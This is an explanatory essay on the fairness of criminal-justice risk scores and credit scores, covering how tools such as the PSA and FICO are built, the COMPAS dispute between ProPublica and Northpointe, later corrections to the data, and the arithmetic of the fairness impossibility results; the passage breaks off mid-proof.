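# Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Justice and Lending, and the Assumption That Machines Are Objective

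## What are risk scores and credit scores, and why were they expected to be fair?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss a court date. A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. American judges consult risk scores when deciding bail, sentences and parole, and American lenders use credit scores to decide who gets a loan and at what price. To build either kind of score, developers collect records of past cases, find which recorded facts were associated with the outcome, and assign points to those facts so that new people can be scored.

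Courts and lenders adopted scores for several reasons, including low cost and the belief that a formula applied in the same way to everybody gives unbiased results where a judge or a loan officer might not. This belief, the assumption of machine objectivity, drew heavy criticism in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica accused a court tool named COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, but the arguments on both sides are much older.

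### How a score is built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment tool whose factors and weights are public. Judges use it after an arrest to help decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and on what conditions. Two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, built it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) and finished it in 2013 (Stanford Law School, 2019).

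They chose three outcomes to predict: failure to appear in court, "new criminal activity" and new violent criminal activity. The second and third are measured from arrest records. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool, uses the more exact label "new criminal arrest" in the current official description, *How the PSA Works*.

The developers then collected 1.5 million pretrial records from nearly 300 American jurisdictions, covering October 2001 to December 2011, but could use only about half. Some records were incomplete, and others were for people who had stayed in jail, whose likelihood of coming to court could not be checked. The remaining 750,000 or so cases all involve defendants who were released at some point before trial.

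The developers then looked for the recorded facts that best predicted each outcome. They had hundreds to choose from, among them employment, residence, drug use and mental health, and they kept nine:

- age at the current arrest
- a violent current charge (with a separate entry for people aged 20 or younger)
- another charge pending at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
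- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

The PSA scores the risk of failure to appear using four of these, the risk of a new arrest using seven, and the risk of an arrest for a violent crime using five, combining some of them. Interview answers did not improve the predictions, so the PSA does not need an interview.

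To weight the factors, the developers used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the method fits an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a recorded fact (for example, 1 if the person has a pending charge and 0 if not), and a computer finds the values of b that best fit the past cases. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, the number by which that fact multiplies the odds when the other facts stay the same. Lowenkamp told Stanford Law School that the PSA's points are these odds ratios, rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in different places. If a pending charge multiplied the odds by 2.8 (an invented figure), it would earn 3 points. Adding the rounded ratios ranks people only approximately as the fitted equation would, because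 the equation multiplies odds ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

The points add up to a total between 0 and 7 for failure to appear and between 0 and 13 for a new arrest, and a conversion table turns each total into a score from 1 to 6. The violence points become a yes-or-no flag. In practice, a score's meaning comes from counting how many people with that score had the predicted outcome. In the developers' data, 10% of people with a new-arrest score of 1 had a new arrest, compared with 30% of those with a 4 and 55% of those with a 6. Even at the highest of the original six levels for violence, only 11.1% of people had a violent arrest while on release.

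Each jurisdiction writes its own Release Conditions Matrix, a table that matches scores to conditions of release. According to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, staff look up the nine factors, software computes the scores and suggests conditions, and the judge reads the result and may set stricter or more lenient conditions than the software suggests.

Developers build an ordinary credit score in much the same way, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). They draw a sample of credit records from one date, then check the same people 18 to 24 months later and sort them into "goods" and "bads". A bad is typically someone who has been at least ninety days late on a payment, or has had a worse outcome such as bankruptcy. A traditional rule of thumb calls for at least 1,500 bads in the sample. The developers divide each characteristic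 into ranges, such as card balances above 90% of the limit, between 50% and 90%, and below 50%, and again use logistic regression to assign points to each range. A typical model has eight to fifteen characteristics. The developers hold back part of the sample to test the model, and drop any characteristics that fail to predict there.

Last, the developer rescales the sum into a convenient number. The most common version of the FICO score, from the Fair Isaac Corporation, runs from 300 to 850, and higher scores indicate lower risk. Payment history accounts for about 35% of its predictive accuracy, existing debt 30%, length of credit history 15%, and types of credit and recently acquired credit about 10% each. According to Fair Isaac, about 40% of new accounts went bad among borrowers below 520, and fewer than 1% among those at 760 or above. Each lender picks its own cut-off.

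Court risk tools are often misleadingly called "AI." *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that most of the tools in use rest on old actuarial statistics. The company behind COMPAS discloses little about it, but attempts to reconstruct the tool suggest that it is close to a simple sum of weighted factors. The only exception in use that the review identifies is a Pennsylvania parole system, which uses a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. More flexible models are probably rare because court data contain few inputs (age, record, pending charges), which leaves little extra pattern for them to find. Lenders have gone further. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes newer credit models with thousands of variables, including whether an applicant fills in forms in capital letters.

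### One table of 1,000 people

One small table can illustrate most of the terms used in the fairness debate. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, a court releases all of them, and a year later a researcher counts the new arrests. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted risk | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
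| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here 250 in 1,000, or 25%. The threshold is the score at which a court treats a person as high risk or a lender refuses credit. If the threshold is a predicted risk of 40%, the court flags the 300 people in the two riskiest rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, here 150 in 300, or 50%.

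The two error rates are calculated separately for people who were later arrested and people who were not. Of the 750 people without a new arrest, the court had flagged 150, so the false positive rate is 20%. Of the 250 people with a new arrest, the court had failed to flag 100, so the false negative rate is 40%. It is easy to get the denominators wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, divides the mistaken flags by everyone flagged, which would give 150 out of 300, or 50%. That figure is the complement of the positive predictive value, and the dispute over COMPAS was mostly about the difference between it and the false positive rate.

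If the court raises the threshold to 70%, it flags only 100 people and is right about 70 of them. The false positive rate falls to 4%, but the false negative rate rises to 72%. Only the court's trade-off between the two kinds of mistake has changed, not the tool or the people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and the table supports this, since nothing in it makes 40% a better choice than 70%.

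Calibration does not depend on the threshold. A score is calibrated if people with a predicted risk of x percent have the outcome x percent of the time. Every row of the table meets this condition; for example, 80 of the 200 people at 40% had a new arrest. A score is calibrated within groups if the same is true in each group separately. A score can be calibrated overall but not within groups. If the 200 people at 40% were 100 men with 50 new arrests and 100 women with 30, the score would be too low for the men and too high for the women.

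Another measure, the AUC, shows how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool has an AUC of about 0.75.

### From parole tables to credit bureaus

Statistical prediction entered American criminal justice through a parole scandal. In 1926, inmates escaping from an Illinois prison killed a deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts, including the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, who built a prediction table for its 1928 report. Stevenson and Cox (2026) describe this history in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive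 Algorithms in Criminal Justice*.

Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees to score each man on 21 factors, such as type of offence, age and previous record, with one point for each favourable factor. In one group of 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 or more favourable factors violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four. Illinois began using parole prediction in 1933, according to Lejins (1962) in *Parole Prediction*, and kept using Burgess's approach for decades.

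Stevenson and Cox argue that the tool grew out of eugenic criminology, which held that people with inferior heredity commit most crime and that the state should confine them indefinitely. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society. Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that much of their evidence is indirect and consists of shared language and assumptions. They also say that a bad origin is not enough reason to reject the tools in use today.

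Three prison psychiatrists had also judged the parolees' prospects. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this result in a book that compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert judges each case, with "statistical" prediction by formula or table. In nearly all the studies Meehl gathered, the formula did as well as the expert or better. That finding has been the main argument for scoring ever since.

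Lenders used point systems before they used statistics. In the 1930s, Kiviat writes, the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and some banks gave applicants points for occupation, income, neighbourhood, marital status and race. In 1941 a doctoral student, David Durand, applied statistical methods to loan records from several dozen lenders and found that women were better risks than men. The industry mostly ignored his work. In the late 1950s Fair Isaac offered its scorecards to 50 lenders and got one reply. Credit managers prided themselves on judging character, and the records were still on paper. Scoring became practical on a large scale only as credit bureaus and lenders computerised their files, from the 1960s on.

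The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. Age posed a problem because many scorecards used it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B* (1976) described an "empirically derived" credit system as one that predicts repayment from a numerical score, with points based on past experience with applicants. The final rules let such a system use age only if it was "demonstrably and statistically sound", and, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977), they set technical standards for developing and validating it. Applicants aged 62 or over could not get fewer points for age than the best-scoring younger group.

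So scoring gained an official definition and a place in regulation. Fair Isaac and its customers had opposed the new bans before Congress, arguing that they interfered with scientific objectivity. The bans passed anyway, and Fair Isaac gained a market. Kiviat writes that the government presented scoring as consistent and free of human prejudice, and that lenders adopted it partly to deflect accusations of discrimination. Fair Isaac's president estimated that by 1979 lenders were using scores in 20 to 30% of credit decisions. In 1995 Freddie Mac, the housing agency that buys mortgages from lenders, brought FICO scores into mortgage lending with a dividing line at 660. Fair Isaac estimated that by 2007 its scores were used in more than 75% of new mortgages.

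### The case for objectivity

The best argument for scores starts with the corrupt and biased decisions they replaced. Illinois officials sold parole. Lenders refused credit to married women who didn't have their husbands' permission, and flagged applications from minorities for extra scrutiny. Department-store credit managers noted how applicants dressed at interviews.

Honest people are also inconsistent. The Federal Reserve Board pointed out that loan officers have different experience, so they look at different facts and weigh them differently. They may also reject an application as soon as it fails one requirement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, without considering whether its strengths make up for that. Under a scoring system, two applicants can get different results only if their information differs. Judges may respond to a defendant's demeanour or to their own fatigue,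 which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class as noise. Anyone can inspect a formula with published weights and, given the data, test it on thousands of cases, which no one can do with a judge's intuition.

Defenders could also point to results. The PSA's developers reported that defendants in each risk category failed at similar rates whatever their race or gender. Arnold Ventures' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Tool Promotes Safety, Equity, Justice* promises judges "objective information". In lending, the Federal Reserve found no evidence in 2007 that scoring had changed the availability or cost of credit markedly more for one demographic group than for others. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, reported this under the headline *Fed Finds No Race Bias in Credit Scoring* (2007), which overstates the finding. The Fed's finding was about changes due to scoring, and large gaps in the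 scores themselves remained: 52% of Black people and 30% of Hispanic people were in the lowest fifth of the distribution, against 16% of white people.

The assumption of machine objectivity runs together four claims, and they need separate evidence.

Consistency is the claim that people with the same recorded facts get the same score. This is true almost by construction, as long as staff enter the facts correctly, but it is a weak guarantee of fairness. One points system from the years before the ban gave white applicants 7 points for their race, Hispanic applicants 4 and Black applicants 0, and a clerk could apply that rule with perfect consistency.

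Blindness, the claim that a score is fair because race, sex and similar traits are not inputs, rules out such a scorecard. The law forbids discrimination on these traits, which are called protected traits. Credit bureau files do not record race, and the main court tools leave it out. But another input can be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a protected trait, as a postcode often does about race. Regulators warned in the 1976 proposal that a factor nobody had banned might still break the law if its effect was to deny credit to a protected group. Lenders now check their inputs for proxies. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around the industry, who described reviews of each input for close correlation with protected traits and lists that sort variables into green, yellow and red.

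Validation is the claim that a score is fair because somebody has checked it against recorded outcomes. The PSA's similar failure rates across races are evidence of this kind. But the check can be no better than the record, and an arrest record shows whom the police arrested, which is not quite the same as who offended. Validation can also conflict with blindness, because a developer who cared only about accuracy would want to use every predictive fact, protected or not. Fair Isaac told Congress roughly this.

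The last claim, transmission, is that whatever fairness the score has carries through to the decision. Judges who see a PSA report can still detain a person with low scores or release one with high scores. Loan officers often have similar discretion. Kiviat cites a 2007 study by Moulton of banks, credit unions and community lenders, which found that lenders often looked for an explanation for a middling or low score, and that a bad score worried them less when the applicant had been punctual and polite.

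## Was COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

COMPAS made different errors for Black and white defendants. Among people who had no new arrest in the two years after their assessment, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been rated medium or high risk. But Black and white defendants with the same rating had roughly the same chance of a new arrest, which was the main defence offered by Northpointe, the tool's maker. Both findings come from the same data and have held up reasonably well in later checks. Whether the difference in errors amounts to bias depends on which kind of equality a court should want. A further charge, that COMPAS scored Black defendants higher than white defendants who were otherwise alike, remains unproven.

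### ProPublica's test

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in the Fort Lauderdale area of Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours was arrested after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. A 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery was arrested for shoplifting tools worth $86.35. On the COMPAS risk scale of 1 to 10, she scored 8 and he scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

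Two cases cannot show a pattern, but ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, provides statistical evidence. The reporters chose Broward County because it is large, it used COMPAS for pretrial release decisions, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from probation, parole and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then looked for later criminal cases on the county clerk's website, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found a matching error rate of 3.75%.

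For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide uses. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The reporters tried to remove everyone with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people.

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk", because the company's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in both. The results for Black and white defendants were:

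| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The separate COMPAS score for violent crime showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It also predicted violence poorly, as only about 20% of the people it rated higher risk had a new arrest for a violent crime.

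The reporters then used a logistic regression to see whether other facts explained the gap in scores. The model used race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and any new arrest in the next two years to predict whether a person would get a higher-risk rating. Race still made a difference when the other factors were the same. A white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest had about an 18% chance of a higher-risk rating under the model, compared with about 26% for a Black man of the same age band and record. The article based its claim that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than comparable white defendants on this result. The equivalent figure for the violence score was 77%.

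### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, which renamed itself equivant in 2017, answered in July 2016 with a 37-page critique. On the company's website, equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that the reporters had used the wrong measure, the false positive rate, which can only be calculated once it is known who was arrested later. A judge reading a score does not know that, but can use the chance that a person with this rating will have a new arrest. That chance was similar for the two groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and the small difference does not suggest that the label overstated the risk of Black defendants.

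The company also objected that the reporters had neglected base rates and had inflated the false positive rate by combining medium with high scores. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addresses each of these points. The reporters had the stronger argument about the threshold. When they counted only high scores as higher risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the rates grew from about two to about three.

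Their answer on base rates was weaker. It relied partly on likelihood ratios, which show how much a higher-risk rating should raise the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The reporters' own table shows the opposite. The likelihood ratio has to be multiplied by the odds before anyone sees the score:

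- Black defendants: 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63% chance of a new arrest
- White defendants: 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or a 59% chance

A higher-risk rating is stronger evidence of a new arrest for white defendants than for Black defendants. But white defendants have a lower base rate of new arrests, so those rated higher-risk are still slightly less likely to be arrested again than Black defendants with the same rating.

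### The criminologists' reply

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second defence, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing, but feared the article would turn policymakers against risk assessment in general. They had a stake in risk assessment, since Lowenkamp had helped build the PSA.

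They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. Under that definition a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, and a difference in average scores is not enough. They applied it to 5,278 Black and white defendants from the Broward data. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, so the score ranked people about equally well within each group. The share with a new arrest was also similar at each level of risk:

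| COMPAS rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues then fitted regressions that predicted a new arrest from age, sex, race and score. Each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. With the score included, being Black multiplied the odds by 1.09, which was not statistically significant. The relationship between score and arrest was no steeper for one race than for the other. They concluded that Black defendants had higher average scores because they had a higher rate of new arrests.

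This is good evidence that a given COMPAS score corresponded to about the same chance of arrest for defendants of both races. It is weaker evidence about offending, since the police may treat the two groups differently.

Flores and colleagues were right to criticize the reporters for treating one racial difference as real when its p-value was 0.0578 in a sample of more than 10,000 people, which is weak evidence. Their criticism of the threshold was less persuasive. They recalculated the errors counting only high scores as higher risk, and reported "a somewhat different pattern of results". But their false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, the same threefold gap that the reporters had found.

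### Two fractions with the same numerator

Neither side had its main figures wrong. They were dividing the same number of people by different totals.

In the Broward table, 805 Black defendants were rated higher risk but had no new arrest. They make up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (the false positive rate) and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk (one minus the positive predictive value). For white defendants the count is 349, which is 23% of the 1,488 with no new arrest and 41% of the 854 rated higher risk. COMPAS therefore looks much harsher on Black defendants by the first measure and slightly harsher on white defendants by the second.

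The reporters were in effect asking for equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Northpointe was asking for predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values across groups. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both when base rates differ, as they did in Broward County.

### An error in the two-year sample

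The Broward data became a standard test case for research on fair algorithms, and other researchers used the files for three years without noticing a mistake in them. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting people's assessment dates (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

The reporters had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had been followed for less than two years and should have been left out. Of these people, the reporters left out those with no new arrest but kept those who had one, because their outcome was already known. As a result, the file wrongly included 998 people, all with new arrests.

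Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes some of the figures by race:

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New arrest among those rated low | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

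The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because 62% of the wrongly included people had a higher-risk rating, compared with 63% of the others with a new arrest.

The correction doesn't change the reporters' best-known finding, but it makes COMPAS look less reliable than either side had said. About half of the white defendants rated higher risk, and 45% of the Black defendants, were not arrested again. The gap in positive predictive value also grows from four percentage points to six, so COMPAS is further from predictive parity than it had appeared. Barenstein notes that Northpointe and the criminologists had both used the faulty file, so the rearrest rates they reported are also too high.

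### Did race itself raise the score?

Unlike the error tables, the regression was meant to test whether race was linked to the score after accounting for age, criminal record and the other recorded facts. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that it failed to do so because of age.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the outside. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed negative weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Age at first arrest also has a negative weight, and everything else in the sum should only raise the score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to people whose first arrest is the current one and who have no other risk factors. If the guide is right, those lowest scores should fall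 on a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues plotted them and found a bend. For the general score, which should have behaved the same way, they estimate that each year of age lowered the score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 points from there to 50, and 0.021 points after that.

"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" concluded that ProPublica's result for race could not be trusted because the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression instead sorted people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). A weaker version of the objection still applies, because the bands treat everyone between 25 and 45 as the same age. Black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so some of the effect of youth could have shown up as an effect of race.

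Rudin and colleagues also subtracted the estimated effect of age from each COMPAS score and used several machine-learning methods to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Adding race hardly helped, reducing the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506 with the most accurate method. They inferred that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after age and criminal history are taken into account.

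That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a modest average difference between two groups may barely change the typical error of a prediction. Neither they nor the reporters had the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the remaining gap comes from those answers. The 45% figure is best read as a gap that the available records do not explain.

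Rudin and colleagues also tested a rule with a single input: predict a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under, and no arrest for everyone else. The false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Those gaps are roughly half the size of the ones COMPAS produced. They report that a simple model using age and the number of prior offences is as unequal as COMPAS. Those two facts, which almost every risk tool uses, can therefore produce unequal error rates without a secret formula or questions about poverty, if one group is younger and has longer records. Whether it is fair to use them is a separate question, but people can at least debate it when the rule is public.

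### Secrecy and wrong inputs

Nobody could settle the argument about age by looking at the formula, because Northpointe treats it as a trade secret. The company replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that the details of how variables are transformed were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and take it as a sign that they had been right about age. The company also said that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables and scoring, but Rudin, Wang and Coker point out that this does not include the person being scored.

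The secrecy matters most when the inputs are wrong. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after a COMPAS assessment that contained a mistake. He found the mistake afterwards but could not show that it had changed his score, because he could not see how the score was calculated.

How often this happens is unclear. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward data with long records of violence and very low violence scores. One person with 28 prior charges, including 11 for robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible score. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless somebody entered the data wrongly or left something out. But some of these people may have been matched to somebody else's criminal record, since the reporters found errors in their own matching. The scores may also look too low because the researchers counted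 charges, whereas the company later said that COMPAS counts arrests.

Critics of COMPAS often overstate how many questions its risk score uses, giving the number as 137. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written after a 2018 study that compared COMPAS with untrained people, says that most of these questions assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them, but ask why the company should collect answers to the rest, including private ones such as whether a person's mother has ever been arrested.

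### Hispanic defendants and women

Predictive parity held approximately between Black and white defendants, but not between Hispanic defendants and others. Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared these last two groups in the Broward data. Among people rated high risk for general reoffending, 57% of Hispanic defendants had a new arrest, compared with 75% of the rest. Among those rated medium risk for violence, the figures were 8% and 27%. Both ratings overstated the risk of Hispanic defendants relative to other people.

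The ratings also distinguished poorly among Hispanic defendants. Those rated high had only slightly more new arrests than those rated medium, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the violence scale, Hispanic defendants rated medium had fewer new arrests than those rated low. Hamilton concludes that the three-level scheme "collapses" for this group.

These results are less certain than the ones for Black and white defendants. Fewer than 900 of the 6,172 people in the main sample were neither Black nor white, so the number of Hispanic defendants at each level must be small. The reporters had also used this sample for their regression, and it probably includes the people whom Barenstein later showed should have been left out. Including them would make the rates too high, though it would not obviously create an 18-point gap between the groups.

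There was a similar problem with women. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe sold a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. These gaps are evidence against COMPAS by Northpointe's own standard, but they received far less attention than the dispute over error rates. They also show the limits of using validation to argue that a score is fair, since comparing two groups reveals little about a third.

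### Pretrial data in a debate about sentencing

Much of the public argument was about sentencing. Angwin and colleagues listed nine states in which judges saw risk assessments when passing sentence, and quoted a warning Eric Holder had given as US attorney general that such scores might worsen unjust disparities. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, as long as the report came with written warnings.

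Everyone in the Broward County sample was assessed before trial, when the county used COMPAS to help decide whether to release people and on what bond. Flores and colleagues' first objection was that the reporters had therefore tested the tool on the wrong population. Northpointe had developed the two reoffending scales for people under supervision after a conviction, and COMPAS has a different scale for pretrial failure.

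This is partly a criticism of the county, because Broward officials were giving the reoffending scales to pretrial defendants and the reporters studied the scores as they were used. Rudin and colleagues also criticise the county, saying it based release decisions on a score meant for parole. It is reasonable to ask how a tool performs in the setting where officials use it, even if its maker intended it for another. But the reporters did not analyse the score for failure to appear, which bears directly on whether a person should be released before trial.

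The objection is stronger for sentencing. People awaiting sentence have been convicted, and their records, ages and rates of new arrest may differ from those of people who have just been arrested. COMPAS's error rates could therefore differ too, so the Broward figures are not estimates of how it performed in Wisconsin or any other state that used it at sentencing. The original analysis also compared scores only with later arrests and did not test whether the scores had changed judges' decisions.

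## Why can a score not meet every fairness criterion at once?

When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect score can satisfy some of the main fairness criteria but not all of them, because the criteria require conflicting values for the same counts of people. The conflict is arithmetic, so it applies to a judge's private estimates of risk as much as to a formula. A score can sometimes nearly meet several criteria at once, mainly when the base rates are similar, the score is very accurate or the court flags few people.

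Researchers published proofs of the conflict within months of the dispute over COMPAS, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s. Specialists in educational and employment testing proposed several definitions of a fair test in those decades and showed that the definitions could not all be met at once.

### Three families of criteria

Each criterion requires a different share to be equal across groups:

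| Criterion | People compared | What must be equal | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Share flagged | P(flag, given group) |
| Equalized odds | People with the same outcome | Share flagged | P(flag, given outcome and group) |
| Predictive parity | People who were flagged | Share who had the outcome | P(outcome, given flag and group) |
| Calibration within groups | People with the same score | Share who had the outcome, which must also match the score | P(outcome, given score s and group) = s |

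Demographic parity requires a court that flags 30% of one group to flag 30% of the other, regardless of what people went on to do. COMPAS failed a different criterion, equalized odds, in Broward County. Predictive parity and calibration form one family because both concern what happened afterwards to people who received a given flag or score. Computer scientists often call these three families independence, separation and sufficiency, respectively.

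A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. In the invented table of 1,000 people used earlier, the court flagged 200 people with a predicted risk of 40% and 100 with a risk of 70%, and half of these 300 people had a new arrest. Suppose that in another group the court flags 100 people at 40% and 200 at 70%. The score is still calibrated, but now 180 of the 300 flagged people, or 60%, have a new arrest, because more of them have the higher predicted risk.

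### The identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a group's base rate, positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) together fix its false positive rate (FPR). The proof needs only the table of outcomes. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. pN people have the outcome, and the court correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones.
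3. The number of mistaken flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The table works this out for two invented groups, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both:

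| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Had the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Mistakenly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Did not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

If the court closed this gap in false positive rates, it would create another gap between the groups. To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, the court would have to flag 280 of its members by mistake. If it still caught 180 of the 300 people with the outcome, group B's PPV would drop to 39%. Alternatively, the court could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep its PPV at 60%, but it would then miss 74% of the people in group A who had the outcome.

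A score can meet every criterion at once in two cases. The first is when the base rates are equal, which makes the first factor in the identity the same for both groups. The second is when every flag is correct, so PPV is 100% and both false positive rates are zero.

The gap in false positive rates matters most when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives flagged people a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the long and short penalties. If a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve 12 extra days on average, and those in group B about 5.

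### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once somebody has chosen a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the score itself. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups (balance for the negative class).
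- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups (balance for the positive class).

The two balance conditions extend equal false positive and false negative rates to scores without a threshold. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score of people with it. If a score is calibrated within a group, the members' scores add up to the number of them who have the outcome, so the group's average score must equal its base rate:

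p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

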